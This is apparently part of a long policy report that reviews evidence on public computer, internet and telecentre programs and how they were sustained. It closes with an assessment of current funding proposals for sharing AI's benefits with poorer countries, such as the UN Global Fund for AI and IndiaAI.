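The US government's E-Rate program, which began paying subsidies in 1998, is funded more like the telecentres. It offered schools and libraries up to $2.25 billion a year toward internet connections. The subsidy covered 20 to 90 percent of the cost, with the highest rates for schools with many poor pupils, according to NBER's *Government Internet Subsidies and Student Achievement*. For comparison, US public schools spent an estimated $3.3 billion on computer hardware, software and training in 1999.

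Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, studied California, which had 13 percent of the country's public school pupils. According to their Education Next article, *World Wide Wonder?*, it was also the only state that had kept full records of school internet access before the subsidy started. By the 2000–01 school year, schools had about 68 percent more connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without the subsidy, but Goolsbee and Guryan found no significant effect on pupils' performance.

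Schools may have had too little time to learn to use the connections. But a later study in North Carolina by Thomas Hazlett, Ben Schwall and Scott Wallsten also found that the subsidy had no real effect, this time on scores on the SAT college admission test. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank there that favors limited government, publicized the result as a lesson about the $25 billion spent by then.

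Evidence from other countries is more mixed. Ecuador's Ministry of Education (2019) summarizes a study in Portugal, where broadband use lowered pupils' results, and one in England, where extra technology funding improved them. Colombia's MinTIC cites research in Brazil that found no effect of internet access on Portuguese or math scores. None of these studies were randomized. The English study tested technology spending in general, so it doesn't directly contradict the disappointing results on internet connections.

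### Studies that found gains

The best evidence that a village computer can raise incomes comes from the India Tobacco Company's e-Choupal kiosks. Aparajita Goyal's dissertation, *Information Technology and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, covers 1,700 kiosks and 45 warehouses that the company opened in Madhya Pradesh starting in October 2000. The kiosks showed farmers wholesale prices for soybeans, and the warehouses let them sell to the company instead of at the usual market.

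In *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, Goyal (2010) compared changes in soy prices at markets that had kiosks nearby with changes at markets that did not have them yet. Prices rose significantly after the kiosks arrived, and farmers planted more soy. The method assumes that the company did not start in places where prices were about to rise anyway. If so, some farmers gained without touching a computer, because buyers at the ordinary markets had to pay more once farmers could sell elsewhere.

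Gyandoot, which opened in the same state in the same year, also published crop prices but did not buy crops, and its price service did little for poor farmers. The India Tobacco Company offered farmers a price and a place to sell at that price. Goyal cannot separate the effect of the price information from that of a large new buyer, but the Gyandoot evaluation suggests that the buyer mattered more.

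Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the undersea cables that reached African coasts around 2010. The cables increased speeds in places already on the land network and did little elsewhere, so Hjort and Poulsen compared changes in employment between the two groups. For example, if employment rose 4 percentage points in connected places and 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 3 points. Using three datasets covering 12 countries, they found large gains in employment, mostly in higher-skill occupations. Less-educated workers also gained, but by a smaller amount. Part of the increase came from new firms and more exporting.

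In a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Roodman (2024) found that most of these results were fragile. They weakened when he located the survey sites differently. A change of satellite at the end of 2009, close to when the cables arrived, affected one measure, the brightness of lights at night. Hjort and Poulsen had also treated only a narrow strip along the land cables as connected, and nearly all their data were too coarse to show who lived inside it. Fast internet may still have created jobs in Africa, but their study is no longer strong evidence that it did.

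A trial in Malawi, which also used a shared room, produced the clearest gain in learning. In *Restricted Access*, Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza (2022) used a lottery to choose pupils at government boarding secondary schools who could use a "digital library" on evenings and weekends for one school year. Its devices opened only Wikipedia. Pupils had no other internet access during term, so the trial compared pupils who could use Wikipedia with pupils who had no access at all. Those with access spent an average of an hour and 20 minutes a week online, and each browsed more than 800 pages.

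English exam scores rose by 0.10 SD on average and by 0.20 SD among pupils who had started in the lower half. Biology scores rose by 0.14 SD in that weaker group, but the average gain across all pupils, 0.06 SD, could have been due to chance. Stronger pupils did not measurably improve in either subject. These results fit poorly with the amplification thesis, under which stronger pupils should gain more. However, the weaker pupils could already read, so the trial provides little evidence about people who cannot. Derksen and colleagues estimated the cost at $4 a month per pupil.

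### What might separate the gains from the disappointments

| What people received | Limited to one main use? | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops in Peru | No | Test scores, school completion | No gain |
| Home computer vouchers in Romania | No | Grades | Worse |
| | | Computer skills, reasoning | Better |
| Home computers in California | No | Grades, test scores | No gain |
| School internet in California | No | Test scores | No gain |
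| Shopping terminals and delivery in China | Yes | Income | No gain |
| | | Cost of shopping | Lower for users |
| Wikipedia room in Malawi | Yes | English scores | Better |
| Price kiosks and warehouses in India | Yes | Soy prices | Higher |
| Undersea cables in Africa | No | Employment | Higher, but disputed |

The table fits the idea that a service with one clear use does better than a general-purpose machine. Shi's small trial also supports this idea. She kept the computers the same and varied how people used them, and only those who read news learned about current events. Derksen and colleagues chose Wikipedia because open access had usually failed to help pupils. In one trial that gave Peruvian children home computers, some with fast internet, those with an open connection mainly used it for videos, social media and games.

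A clear use is not enough, however. People wanted to make phone calls, but in a randomized evaluation of community phone networks in remote Philippine villages, only four of the seven sites sustained strong use, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Mobile Network Adoption*. Success depended heavily on the village's wealth and existing phone access. People also did not always want the use in advance. Few pupils in Malawi had probably wanted an encyclopedia, but they read it, partly because the room offered nothing else.

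Private upkeep explains less of the difference in results. The India Tobacco Company had good reason to keep its kiosks working, since it bought crops through them. But a private company also ran the Chinese terminals, which did not raise incomes, and most of the private kiosks around Melur closed. Broken machines cannot explain the result in California, where pupils had computers at home and used them. Programs may need good upkeep over several years, but upkeep does not make a computer useful for schoolwork.

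Skills and teaching better explain the school results. The Peruvian teachers hardly changed their lessons. Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a brief on the follow-up, notes that gains from technology in developing countries often come from structured programs, such as after-school sessions with extra teaching time and guided learning. It is hard to tell how much of those gains came from the computers rather than the extra hours.

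Training adults has had modest results so far. *E-Governance, Land Rights, and Community Mobilization in Bihar, India* (Nickow and Kumar, 2021) reports a randomized trial that combined lessons in using Bihar's online land records with village organizing. Participants reported using the internet more, and their use of government programs and civic activity showed several modest changes. The pandemic cut back both the program and the research, so a full version might have achieved more.

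The outcome a study measures may matter as much as any of these factors. Nearly all the studies of general-purpose computers measured schoolwork, while the studies of kiosks and cables measured prices or jobs. In Romania, the same children did worse at school and better on computer tests. A researcher who had tested only computer skills would have called the Romanian and Peruvian programs successes. With so few studies, nobody can fully separate the effect of a clear purpose from the effect of measuring something close to that purpose. Even so, because of the trials in Guizhou and Malawi, there is better evidence that a clear purpose helps than that private upkeep does.

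### From laptops and cables to shared centers

The school results are a reason not to expect a telecentre to improve children's grades, because a child in Peru had her own laptop and a child using a village kiosk for an hour a week would have had much less access. But people usually went to a telecentre because they wanted something from it, and some paid for a course, while the Peruvian pupils received laptops whether they wanted them or not. The pupils' average results could therefore understate what a keen student gained from a computer course.

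The improvement in computer skills in Peru and Romania makes it more believable that people learned such skills at public venues, as many users reported. The improvement does not show that the skills led to work. Cueto and colleagues found no increase in university enrollment, and their study did not measure earnings. *Impact of Internet Connectivity in Rural Areas on Labor Outcomes* (Ferreira, Fontenelle-Weber and Fontes, 2025) describes a registered trial in Brazil that gives rural households computers, a year of fiber internet and digital training, then measures employment. If employment rises, it will be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

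The African cables are the least relevant evidence. They sped up connections for whole towns, including employers, and part of the gain that Hjort and Poulsen reported came from firms that opened or exported more. A room with four computers doesn't speed up any firm's connection. The e-Choupal result is more relevant because it concerns village kiosks, but most telecentres had no company ready to buy what the villagers produced.

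A proper trial of telecentres would also be hard to run. If 5 percent of residents use a center, as at Melur, and it raises their incomes by 10 percent, average income in the village goes up by half a percent. A household survey would almost certainly miss that, even across a hundred villages. Researchers could instead invite people at random to use a center that already exists. But in Guizhou, 49 percent of the people Shi had asked to wait came anyway, compared with 58 percent of the news group. With a gap that small, if using the center raised a person's test score by 10 points, the invited group's average would be only about 1 point higher.

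## Programs that lasted

Some public computers have stayed in use, though no trial has measured how much telecentres help the people who live near them. American public libraries have offered free computer use since the 1990s. The Akshaya centers in Kerala, which began opening in 2002, were still running when researchers interviewed their owners for a study published in 2018.

Survivors alone can mislead, so each success needs checking against similar programs that failed.

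### Who uses American library computers

In 1996, 28 percent of US public libraries offered visitors internet access. By 2010 almost every branch offered it free. *Opportunity for All* (Becker, Crandall and colleagues, 2010) was the first large national study of the people who used it. It drew on a telephone survey of 3,176 people, 44,881 online questionnaires collected through more than 400 libraries, and 319 interviews in four places. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the federal agency that gives grants to libraries, commissioned the study.

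According to IMLS's *U.S. IMPACT Study Second Report*, nearly a third of Americans aged 14 and over, about 77 million people, had used a library's computers or wireless connection in the previous year. Among people below the poverty line, the share was 44 percent, about 1.4 times the share for the public in general. At the Melur kiosks, the same ratio for people living in thatched houses was 0.39.

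The American figure is also more reliable than most counts of telecentre users, because a telephone survey reaches people who never visit. But poor Americans in 2009 had far more schooling than poor villagers in Tamil Nadu, so they probably found a free service easier to use.

Sixty percent of users had used the library connection to keep in touch with people or pursue hobbies, 42 percent for education, 40 percent for work and 37 percent for health. Of the 30 million who used it for work, 76 percent looked for jobs, and 68 percent of those submitted an application online, or roughly 15 million people in one year. Two thirds of users got help from staff or volunteers.

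More than three quarters of users could also get online at home, at work or elsewhere, so fewer than 20 million people depended on the library alone. The reported benefits are probably overstated too. Of the users who looked up exercise and fitness, 84 percent said they had decided to change their habits, but many presumably didn't change them.

### Who pays for the libraries

Towns and counties provide most of the money for public libraries. In 2024, Missouri's libraries received $332 million of their $377 million from local sources and $3.4 million from the federal government, according to the Missouri Secretary of State. The Nebraska Library Commission reports that local governments supplied 94 percent of that state's library revenue. Federal money made up less than 0.1 percent, although some federal grants help libraries indirectly through state agencies.

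Local funding protected the libraries when the federal government tried to shrink the agency that funds them, the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS). According to *Public Libraries* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, a March 2025 executive order required IMLS to shrink to the minimum set by law. A federal court threw out the cuts in November, and the agency reinstated its grants. Even if the cuts had stood, most towns would still have paid their librarians.

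The computers also share a building, staff and opening hours with the library's other services, so computer use alone doesn't have to justify the building. Missouri's libraries had about 17.6 million visits and 2.1 million computer sessions, or one session for every eight or nine visits.

People came to need library computers less. Public libraries recorded 333.9 million computer sessions in 2013, 9.2 percent fewer than in 2010, according to infoDOCKET's *IMLS Releases FY 2013 Public Libraries Survey Report and Dataset* (2016). In Connecticut, sessions fell from nearly 6 million in 2006 to under 1 million in 2022, according to Government Technology's *Are Public Computers in Libraries Becoming Obsolete?* The pandemic explains some of that fall, since IMLS's *Public Library Trends Between FY 2018 and FY 2023* (2026) shows that visits were still recovering in 2022. But people had also bought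 their own devices. Missouri's libraries now count more than five Wi-Fi uses for every session on a library computer.

A kiosk that lost five sixths of its customers would close, but the libraries let people bring their own laptops and phones and kept serving the smaller number who still needed a computer.

Poor places raise less local funding. GAO found that small rural towns and high-poverty areas have a more limited tax base and fewer people to write grant applications. About 70 percent of libraries have put off repairs, and 39 percent have a backlog of more than $100,000. Most Americans live within a ten-minute drive of a library, but nearly a million live more than 40 minutes from one. A permanent budget doesn't necessarily grow. Local funding rose only 0.7 percent in 2024, the smallest increase since 2015, according to Library Journal's *What's Up, What's Down*.

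### American centers that depended on grants

The US Department of Education began funding community technology centers in 1999. Congress gave the program $65 million in 2001, half that in 2002 and nothing in 2006, according to the department's *Community Technology Centers* (2006). The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Subpart 11*, required applicants to find at least half of the cost elsewhere and explain how they would keep going after the federal money ended, but a plan didn't guarantee the money to continue.

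The government stopped because it considered the centers no longer necessary. In February 2002 the Commerce Department suggested that federal programs and the market had narrowed the digital divide enough, and the Bush administration announced that it would phase out the grants, according to Pew Research Center (2003). This was at best premature, since Census figures from 2001 showed that the richest households were still four times as likely as those earning under $25,000 to have the internet at home.

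For *Case Study of Technology Access and Learning in Twelve Communities*, Michalchik and Penuel (2003) sent teams to 12 of the 173 organizations then receiving grants. They chose organizations whose own reports looked good, so these should have been among the stronger ones. Even so, most expected to cut services when the grant ended, and nearly all expected to keep their computers but lose skilled staff. The centers with the best prospects had either added computers to a strong existing program or joined with other centers to share trainers and technical help.

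*Developing Sustainable Resource Streams in Community Technology Centers Through Partnerships* (Bohland, 2002) shows how centers replaced federal money. Of the 153 centers surveyed, 52 percent had federal money when they started. Among the 83 open for more than two years, 31 percent had federal money, while half received money from foundations or companies. The survey did not follow the same centers over time, and it left out centers that had closed.

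Bohland found that directors of centers belonging to a national body or government department were less confident about the future than directors of independent centers. Bohland guessed that this was because they depended on the parent organization's budget and saw no easy way to find other money. If so, joining a bigger organization helps a center only when that organization's own income is secure.

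The 2009 stimulus funded public computer centers again, on a larger scale. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave more than $200 million to set up or improve them, and NTIA's *Adoption Resources* says that public libraries ran more than 2,000 of the centers. The official evaluation, ASR Analytics' *Social and Economic Impacts of the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program* (2014), counted 3,300 centers and 46,000 computers in all.

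In the spring of 2014, the evaluators called the eight computer-center grantees in their sample to ask what had happened to their programs. A Florida university still had its grant, so it was too early to tell whether its program would last without one. A Texas group reported that all 94 of its centers were open, and South Carolina's technical colleges reported that all 71 of theirs were. Michigan's libraries continued the training with their own money and staff, and West Virginia's job centers kept up everything they had done under the grant. Delaware's library agency kept most of its services going with state money and expanded its centers. The other two grantees cut back more clearly. The housing authority in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended drop-in access to keep its courses going, and the Urban League in Las Vegas cut back training and handed some centers to the city.

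In one South Carolina program, colleges that had used the grant for equipment and paid their own trainers taught about as much as before, while those that had used it to pay trainers taught less.

These results look much better than those in South Africa, where a third of the centers had stopped operating at an average age of perhaps two years. The difference is probably real, since most of the American centers were in libraries and colleges that would have been open anyway. But the first grants had ended only about 18 months before the calls. The grantees were also reporting on themselves to a contractor their funder had hired, and NTIA had picked the sample.

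The centers' survival is weak evidence of how much they achieved. ASR Analytics estimated that they had raised participants' incomes by $94 million by shortening their job searches, but it took the size of that effect from other research rather than measuring it. Chang (2021), in *Broadband technology opportunities program public computer center grants and residential broadband adoption*, found no significant rise in home connections in counties whose libraries had received grants and added many computers. Someone with a free connection at the library has less reason to buy one for home, so this result is not strong evidence against the centers.

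Congress tried again in 2021 with the Digital Equity Act, which provided $2.75 billion for similar work. The Trump administration cut it off in 2025, CT Mirror reported. The director of a training center in Cleveland told Signal Cleveland that she might have to lay off staff and close a branch that had been open for about two years. In a National Digital Inclusion Alliance survey of groups that do this work (NDIA, 2026), 60 percent said demand had risen and almost half said their resources had shrunk.

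Britain's UK online centres relied more on existing places from the start. From 2000 the government put computers and basic lessons into libraries, colleges and community groups, and within a few years England had about 6,000 centers. A charity that grew out of the program, the Good Things Foundation, still supports a network of local groups that teach digital skills. The original centers did not necessarily survive with the network, but their hosts had other reasons to stay open when government funding changed.

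### What government paperwork pays an operator

India tried to give its kiosks a permanent source of income. Under its National e-Governance Plan, private operators invest in Common Service Centres, and the government lets them issue certificates, take bill payments and submit applications. The first phase covered 90,000 centers in 23 states. By 2011 many were closing, according to *Financial Sustainability of E-Governance Embedded Rural Telecentres (EGERT) in India* (Naik, Basavarajppa and Joshi, 2011). The scheme grew anyway, and by 2024 the government, which promotes it, counted more than 500,000 centers. That count does not show how many operators make a living.

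Naik and colleagues explain the operator's problem with a simple condition. In a simplified form, a center covers its costs if

*N* × [*d*₁(*p*₁ − *c*₁) + *d*₂(*p*₂ − *c*₂) + …] ≥ *C*

where *N* is the number of households nearby, *d* is how often an average household buys each service in a month, *p* is what the center earns per sale, *c* is what the sale costs it, and *C* is its fixed monthly cost. Putting a center closer to people makes *N* smaller. Karnataka's earlier centers each served about 80,000 people, and many of them were not financially viable. The new ones would each serve about 10,000. Raising prices drives villagers away, so the operator has to sell more kinds of service or sell each one more often.

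Naik's institute led a pilot of 15 such centers in Karnataka. Each cost Rs 15,320 a month on average, including loan payments on the equipment.

| Monthly income per center | Rs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of land records | 860 | Villagers |
| Certificates | 790 | Villagers |
| Phone and television payments | 500 | Villagers |
| Video lessons for schoolchildren | 3,200 | District administration |
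| Keeping village council records | 5,000 | Government |
| Keeping records of a public jobs program | 5,000 | Government |
| **Total** | **15,350** | |

The center kept half of the Rs 15 fee for a certificate. To cover its costs from certificates alone, it would have had to issue more than 2,000 a month, or about one for every household in its area. It issued about 105, along with about 170 land records, and together these covered 11 percent of its costs.

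The center's budget balanced because of its record-keeping contracts, which brought in Rs 10,000 a month however many people walked in. Without them, it would have covered about a third of its costs. In practice the contracts were a subsidy, paid in exchange for clerical work that village officials had been doing by hand.

But the government had only promised to pay for the records and the video lessons, which made up 86 percent of the income in the table. So the pilot showed that if officials kept their promises, a center could break even.

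Naik and colleagues also studied two Akshaya centers in Kerala, which took in an average of Rs 18,700 a month and had costs of Rs 17,600. They attribute most of this income to government services, but their total for those services includes Rs 7,000 from booking tickets and Rs 3,500 from a children's summer course designed by the chip company Intel. Bill payments, ration cards and open-university courses brought in Rs 5,200, or 28 percent. The centers had steady official work but also needed a good deal of ordinary business.

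### When the official work stops

Parthasarathy and colleagues had doubted that Rural E-seva's government services would outlast the official who started the project. Mishra and Unny (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Rural Entrepreneurs in Telecentre Sustainability*, interviewed 28 Rural E-seva operators and 50 from Akshaya. One Rural E-seva operator said that about 90 percent of the services had closed and blamed frequent changes in leadership. Another said that only bill payment was still active.

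Akshaya started with a computer literacy campaign and few services, and the state and private companies added more over time. Some operators also added their own. One began offering money exchange after noticing that many of his neighbors were leaving for jobs in the Persian Gulf. Mishra and Unny found that operators who could repair their own machines, and those who kept visiting villagers, did better than others with the same government services. However, they interviewed whoever was convenient and could not interview operators who had already given up.

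Bangladesh's Union Digital Centres use a similar arrangement. The government opened about 4,500 of them in 2010, one for nearly every union council, the lowest tier of local government. The council provides a room, and usually two local people, a man and a woman, run the center and live on fees for birth registrations, forms, exam results and similar work. The free room saves an operator little, since Naik and colleagues valued the equivalent space in Karnataka at only Rs 500 a month. The location helps more, because people with business at the council are already there. The operator also depends on the council's goodwill.

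### What citizens pay when the counter closes

A village center can save people a long trip. In Karnataka the average village is 18 kilometers from the town with the sub-district offices and 3 kilometers from its council, where the pilot centers were. Distance matters most for girls, whose families often don't want them out late. In three areas near the pilot centers, 31 of 213 boys in government secondary schools went to private tutoring, compared with 9 of 197 girls. When the centers tried video lessons at school on Saturdays, every girl at school that day could attend.

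Kiosk operators can overcharge more when the government closes its own counter, which is tempting because it saves money and sends the operator more customers. Suppose a certificate costs Rs 10 at the town office, and the trip costs a laborer Rs 60 in bus fare and lost wages. He will pay up to Rs 70 at the kiosk, so he can still come out ahead if the operator charges more than the official Rs 15 fee. If the town office stops issuing certificates, that limit disappears. He might then pay several hundred rupees for a certificate his daughter needs to claim a Rs 1,000 scholarship. An official price list helps only if somebody enforces it. Keeping the old counter open, or licensing a second operator nearby, gives him another choice.

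American government offices have also moved their paperwork online, and libraries now do much of the work of helping people with it. Becker and colleagues estimated that more than 26 million people used library connections for government or legal business in a year. More than half of them downloaded forms, and librarians helped people apply for disaster aid. The help is free to visitors, but town library budgets pay for what federal agencies used to provide at their own desks. For this reason, Becker and colleagues asked agencies to support the libraries.

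### Causes or survivors

| Program | Who pays the running costs | What brings people in | Who maintains the equipment | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public libraries | Local taxpayers | Books, events, free internet, staff help | The library | People far from a branch, towns with little tax money |
| US Community Technology Centers | Federal grants at first, then foundations, donations and fees | Free or cheap classes | The center or its host | People without transport, anyone whose center lost its staff |
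| US stimulus centers | Mostly libraries and colleges, after the grant | Job searches, training | The host | People who needed a trainer where classes shrank |
| UK online centres | Host organizations, with public grants | Basic lessons | The host | People with no host nearby |
| India's Common Service Centres | The operator, from fees and government contracts | Certificates, bills, tickets | The operator | People who can't pay, places with too few customers |
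| Bangladesh's Union Digital Centres | The operator, from fees, in a council's room | Official forms and records | The operator | People who can't pay |

Official paperwork and a library location do not explain well why some programs lasted. The kiosks in Sirsa, around Melur and in West Godavari had official paperwork, but their services stopped when officials changed jobs. Gyandoot kept some of its services and still attracted few people. Being in a library is no guarantee either, since most of the libraries on the lists that Sey and colleagues checked had no public computers.

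A better explanation for why some programs lasted is that someone had a continuing reason to pay for them. American towns wanted to keep the libraries they had before computers arrived. The charity that ran kiosks around Melur had other income, and the India Tobacco Company needed its e-Choupals to buy crops. The centers that closed had typically received a computer from a funder that planned to leave, and their operators had to pay for everything else from fees.

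One exception to this explanation is the sugarcane cooperative in Warana, which paid the whole cost of its kiosks and still considered closing them because farmers used them for little beyond messages that a phone could carry. Strong organizations may also simply succeed at most things, including running computer rooms. No funder has assigned centers to hosts at random, so the evidence cannot rule that out.

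Such programs may cost less than they seem to. Each Karnataka pilot center cost about Rs 184,000 a year, including equipment, or Rs 18 (about 40 US cents) for each of the 10,000 people nearby. Missouri's libraries spend $58 a year per resident, though that also covers books, buildings and a large staff. A state government could probably have paid the Rs 18 directly, but the operators had to persuade one department after another to keep sending them work.

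## Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

The Karnataka centers balanced their budgets only if officials kept promises to pay for clerical work. Most current plans for sharing AI's benefits also depend on promised money, often in much larger amounts. AI benefit sharing means any deliberate scheme to spread the gains from AI beyond the companies and countries that build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the AI policy research center GovAI, sorts these schemes into those that share resources such as computing power and data, those that widen access to AI systems, and those that pass on part of the money AI earns. A country can get a good deal of computing power and millions of free accounts without receiving any of the money.

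### Funds to build national capacity

In September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, 2025), sorts countries into five tiers.

| Tier | What a country typically has | Likely sources of money |
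|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, little data, usually no AI strategy | Its own budget, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, some pilot projects | Mostly the same |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized data centers, a working strategy, some start-ups | Development banks, philanthropy and private partners together |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, stable power, advanced cloud services | The same mix, with more private money |
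| 4, "AI developers" | The ability to train large models | Private investors and lenders |

The report proposes a minimum capacity for every tier 0 country, made up of skills, data, existing AI models to adapt, a national strategy, links with other countries, and compute, which is the computing power, mostly specialized chips, used to train and run AI models. A country with this minimum would have a small amount of local compute, rent more over the internet, and adapt open models to its own languages and needs instead of building its own large model. It could then try AI in public services, train its regulators, and take part in setting international standards. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

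Guterres suggested starting a Global Fund for AI with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years and close once it met its goals. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund covered all of them, $3 billion would be about $33 million each, or $8 million a year for four years.

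Telecentre planners also expected the subsidy to be temporary. Guterres's report describes private loans as extremely hard to get in tier 1 as well as tier 0. A country that moved up from tier 0 to tier 1 would have a better chance with development banks, but would still need public or donor money for years.

Several of the report's financing ideas come from other fields:

- Technology companies could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. The report cites two models, universal service funds and an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Governments make people pay both of those, whereas a technology company could decline to donate and leave the cost to its competitors.
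- Donors could promise payments over 10 to 20 years, and the fund could borrow against the promises by selling bonds, as the vaccine alliance Gavi has done. If donors promised $100 million a year for ten years, investors wanting 4 percent interest would pay about $811 million today. This suits vaccines, which protect a child for years. It suits computers less well, because donors would still be paying for the first machines long after they wore out.
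- Creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if its government spent the same amount on AI capacity. The country gains only if it would otherwise have repaid the debt.
- The fund could release money as countries reached agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. Possible targets include installing a minimum amount of compute, training a set number of specialists or writing a strategy. A government could meet all of these without anyone using the computers.

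The report's evidence that training works is weak. It states that "over 87 per cent" of a German program's graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But a single official does not implement a national strategy alone, and many governments were writing such strategies in those years anyway.

Guterres's case for the money is partly moral and partly commercial. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. He also argued that the companies building AI would gain from its spread. According to his own report, however, returns in the poorest countries are too low to attract enough private investment, which weakens this argument.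 Companies might profit later if those countries grew richer, but companies that hadn't contributed could sell there too.

The fund still seemed to be only a proposal in late 2026. The UN's page on the commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it completed. When the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on setting up the fund. Two civil society groups, CCG and GNI (2026), asked the Dialogue in a submission to take the idea forward. When the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, still called the fund "proposed" and asked governments to establish it (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

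The UN already has a small digital fund. By March 2026, 12 donors, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, had committed $8.6 million to it, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The Global Fund's target is about 350 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair, because the existing fund mostly pays for coordination, meetings and standards and never sought billions. But it has been collecting money since 2023, and no donor has given more than about $2 million.

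A cheaper part of Guterres's plan has moved faster. He invited governments to link their AI training centers in a UN-supported network. The network opened in Geneva on July 5, 2026, with members from 19 countries and organizations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Centers in China, India and Senegal were among those that led the preparations. Members plan to share courses, data and computing. Fudan hosts the Chinese center, so its account is naturally favorable. The members have signed a framework, which doesn't show that anyone has taken a course.

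### Large African funds

In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. The United Nations report praised recent announcements like this one but warned that several had no clear source of money. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. Its target is $1 billion a year for ten years (UNDP, 2026). The sponsors describe their job as "orchestrating" the money, and it is not clear how much of it would be their own. In each country, they plan to identify where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together to pay for them. Examples include spoken farming advice in local languages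 and credit tools for market traders. They will start in five countries and want to reach 20 by the end of 2027. They met in October 2026 to move from launch to delivery but announced no payments.

The sponsors argue that the capital already exists but lacks a shared focus, and that wide use of AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035. They say the initiative can contribute to 25 million jobs. Ten billion dollars spread over that many jobs is $400 each, so nearly all of the cost of creating them would have to be funded from elsewhere.

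Less than four weeks later, another African proposal appeared with the same headline figure. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Akinwumi Adesina, the African Development Bank's former president, wanted a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion. The two proposals' totals cannot simply be added together, because the sponsors would be asking many of the same governments, banks and investors for money. Guterres's report lists competition between funds as a risk.

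A solidarity fund for technology has been tried before. The Digital Solidarity Fund, backed by African leaders, opened in Geneva in 2005 and asked companies that won public technology contracts to give 1 percent of the contract's value. It raised little and closed within a few years. At a 2025 UN review of internet policy, Yu Ping Chan of UNDP brought up the fund in a discussion of which financing mechanisms had worked and which hadn't, according to IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026).

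Civil society groups have objected to the aims of capacity funds as well as their finances. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, criticize the UN for assuming that more access to AI is good in itself and that a lack of it is a deficit to fill. They say this overlooks who profits when AI spreads and whether AI works in development projects at all. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they note that critics said much the same about the UN's earlier digital programs. The South Centre wants more access, but argues that access isn't inclusion unless people also gain the ability to use AI. The Geneva meeting's co-chairs similarly called for "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

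The main government objection has come from the United States, which either stayed away from the Geneva meeting or remained on its margins. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was talking about rules rather than money for poor countries, and American companies could give to a voluntary fund without their government's backing. But the United States has the most AI companies that a fund could ask for money, and its government is the least willing to see the UN lead on AI.

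### Shared computing power and public models

Other programs provide compute directly, usually by subsidizing chips that researchers and small companies could not afford alone. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and a large model needs thousands of them.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The government uses tenders to sign up private data center companies, which own most of the chips, and pays up to 40 percent of the hourly price for approved start-ups, researchers and students. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 GPUs, and a user could rent one for under Rs 100 (a little more than a dollar) an hour. The mission also supports Indian companies that build models for Indian languages.

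The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American researchers and students compute, data and models. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and a group of companies, which donated much of the computing time. Congress had not passed a bill to make NAIRR permanent by the end of 2025, but the foundation offered up to $35 million that year for an operations center to succeed the pilot.

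Current AI is a partnership between governments, foundations and companies that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It makes grants for what its founders call public interest AI, such as data sets and tools that anyone can reuse, in areas that commercial developers neglect.

| Program | Planned or sought | Money or support that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | None announced; still a proposal in July 2026 |
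| AI 10 Billion | $10 billion over ten years | None announced by October 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Rs 10,372 crore over five years | Rs 551 crore budgeted for 2024–25, later cut to Rs 173 crore |
| NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years | Donated computing in a pilot; up to $35 million offered for an operations center |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million committed at the launch |

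The first-year cut in India means that the figure of Rs 10,372 crore is a poor guide to what researchers received. The cut does not prove that the mission was failing, because spending was bound to start slowly. Tenders take time, and the subsidy is due only when somebody rents a chip.

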